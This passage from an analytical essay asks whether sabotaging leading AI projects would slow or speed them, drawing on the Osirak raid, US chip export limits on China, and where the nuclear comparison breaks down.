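Iraq could greatly expand its nuclear program in response to the Osirak raid because the program had been small. Critics of the raid say its staff grew 17.5-fold, though the figures are disputed. Leading AI projects are already too large to grow that much. If Amazon alone multiplied its planned capital spending for 2026 by 17.5, the total would equal about an eighth of US annual GDP.

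In the model from the start of this account, an attack accelerates a program only if the increase in effort (m) outweighs both the damage and the loss of efficiency from secrecy (c). If dispersing an AI project triples its costs, as in Rahman's example, then c is one-third, and the project must triple its effort just to keep its old pace. Iraq could have tripled its effort easily, but a company already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year would find it much harder, and chip factories might not be able to make enough chips.

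A government could expand an AI project faster by giving it chips the country already has than by waiting for factories to make more. A project with a tenth of the country's AI chips would have ten times as many if it received the rest. The other developers would have to stop, and the project might not use their chips well. Hymans blames Saddam's treatment of his scientists for much of Iraq's failure to build a nuclear weapon, and a government that merged rival AI companies in an emergency could make similar mistakes.

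State control could also remove restraints that companies accept voluntarily. The head of a national project under foreign attack would struggle to justify a pause like Anthropic's six-week delay. The project might then reach dangerous capabilities sooner and less safely with the same chips and staff.

MIRI emphasizes motive. If leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world, a delay won't persuade them to give up. But these leaders are presumably already trying as hard as they can, so an attack can't make them try much harder. An attack would increase effort most in a country whose leaders don't yet believe this.

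China may be such a country. Mazarr reports that most Chinese experts see AI as a gradual competition in which using the technology widely matters as much as having the best model. Delaney says influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. An American attack could change their minds and lead China into a race it would not otherwise have joined, much as Braut-Hegghammer thinks the Osirak raid started a weapons program in Iraq.

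### What chip export limits suggest

Nobody has sabotaged a leading AI project on a large scale, as far as the public knows. The closest test is the American ban on selling China the most advanced AI chips, which began in 2022. Like sabotage, it aims to slow a rival by depriving it of compute.

China has remained short of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that only 1.12 million of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, about 5.5 percent, were attributed to China, although some chips with unknown owners could be there too. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that China trailed the United States or did not clearly lead it in funding, talent, models and compute, but would probably be a close second. NIPP, an American defense think tank, also considers China behind in AI models and the hardware to run them.

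Chinese developers are further behind in chips than in performance. Amodei says the performance gap is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. But if the world's compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, a country with 5.5 percent of it has about as much as the whole world had three years earlier.

Supporters of the limits conclude that they worked and that China found ways around them. Anthropic attributes the strength of Chinese models to talented researchers, loopholes in the rules, and the distillation of American models, and it wants the government to close the loopholes. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from tighter limits, but its explanation fits the small gap in performance.

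The opposite reading is that the limits pushed China to rely less on American technology. DeepSeek is the usual example, since its developers credited better algorithms for much of their success. Scarce chips give engineers a strong reason to use each one efficiently. But cheaper methods are valuable to any company, so DeepSeek might have looked for them even without the limits.

The same difficulty affects evidence about China's chip industry. China announced its Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015 and a national AI plan in 2017, years before the limits, so it would have spent heavily on technology anyway. Growth in Chinese chip production or state subsidies since 2022 would support the view that the limits pushed China toward self-reliance only if it exceeded the growth that would have happened without them. Historians of Iraq face the same question about whether Saddam would have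 enriched uranium without the Osirak raid.

Both readings may be right, because the limits could hold China back for several years while encouraging an industry there that later makes the limits useless. So far, Chinese developers have stayed close behind but have not caught up, which is weak evidence against the strongest claims on either side.

Trade limits are an imperfect guide to the effects of sabotage. They restrict new chips but leave a developer's existing ones running, and announcing them gives buyers time to stockpile. Sabotage can kill people and set fire to buildings on another country's soil, so it would probably provoke a stronger reaction. Trade limits also give China little reason to hide its data centers, because they don't threaten to destroy the centers.

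Most important, the limits apply to a country that is behind. Chinese companies can make up for missing chips by learning from American models. If China sabotaged the leading American developer, that company would have no better model to copy. The same loss of compute might therefore delay a leader more than it has delayed China.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

Most of an AI project's knowledge would survive an attack, as it would in a weapons program. The project's leaders would have new reasons to spread out and conceal their work, and outsiders would have trouble measuring their response. An attack would also work best before anyone could prove that the project was dangerous, the same paradox that Kreps and Fuhrmann found in nuclear strikes. MIRI therefore wants deterrence to begin much earlier, with chip factories and large concentrations of compute.

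The best targets of that kind are often in other countries. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print them. Israel could attack Iraq's program by bombing a reactor in Iraq, but a state that attacked either company to sabotage a rival's AI project would also harm a third country and AI developers everywhere.

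AI development also has no agreed endpoint comparable to a state getting a nuclear bomb. NIPP argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a type of weapon that inspectors can count and limit. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps. If he is right, counterfactual delay is hard even to define for AI, and the more useful measure is how much sabotage changes one country's lead over another. That change could be small if the follower depends on copying the leader.

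The targets of AI sabotage would also be far more dangerous to attack. None of the countries attacked in the 16 cases Kreps and Fuhrmann studied had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both do. Fear of retaliation might prevent sabotage altogether, or limit it to covert acts that cause short delays.

Iran has kept inspectors out of most of its nuclear sites since the attacks. AI projects have no international inspectors, and outsiders learn about them largely from companies that publish models, sell services and apply for building permits. Sabotage could end much of that openness, although governments may end it anyway. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* raises the possibility that China's most powerful model will remain inside laboratories and ministries, with outsiders hearing only rumors of it.
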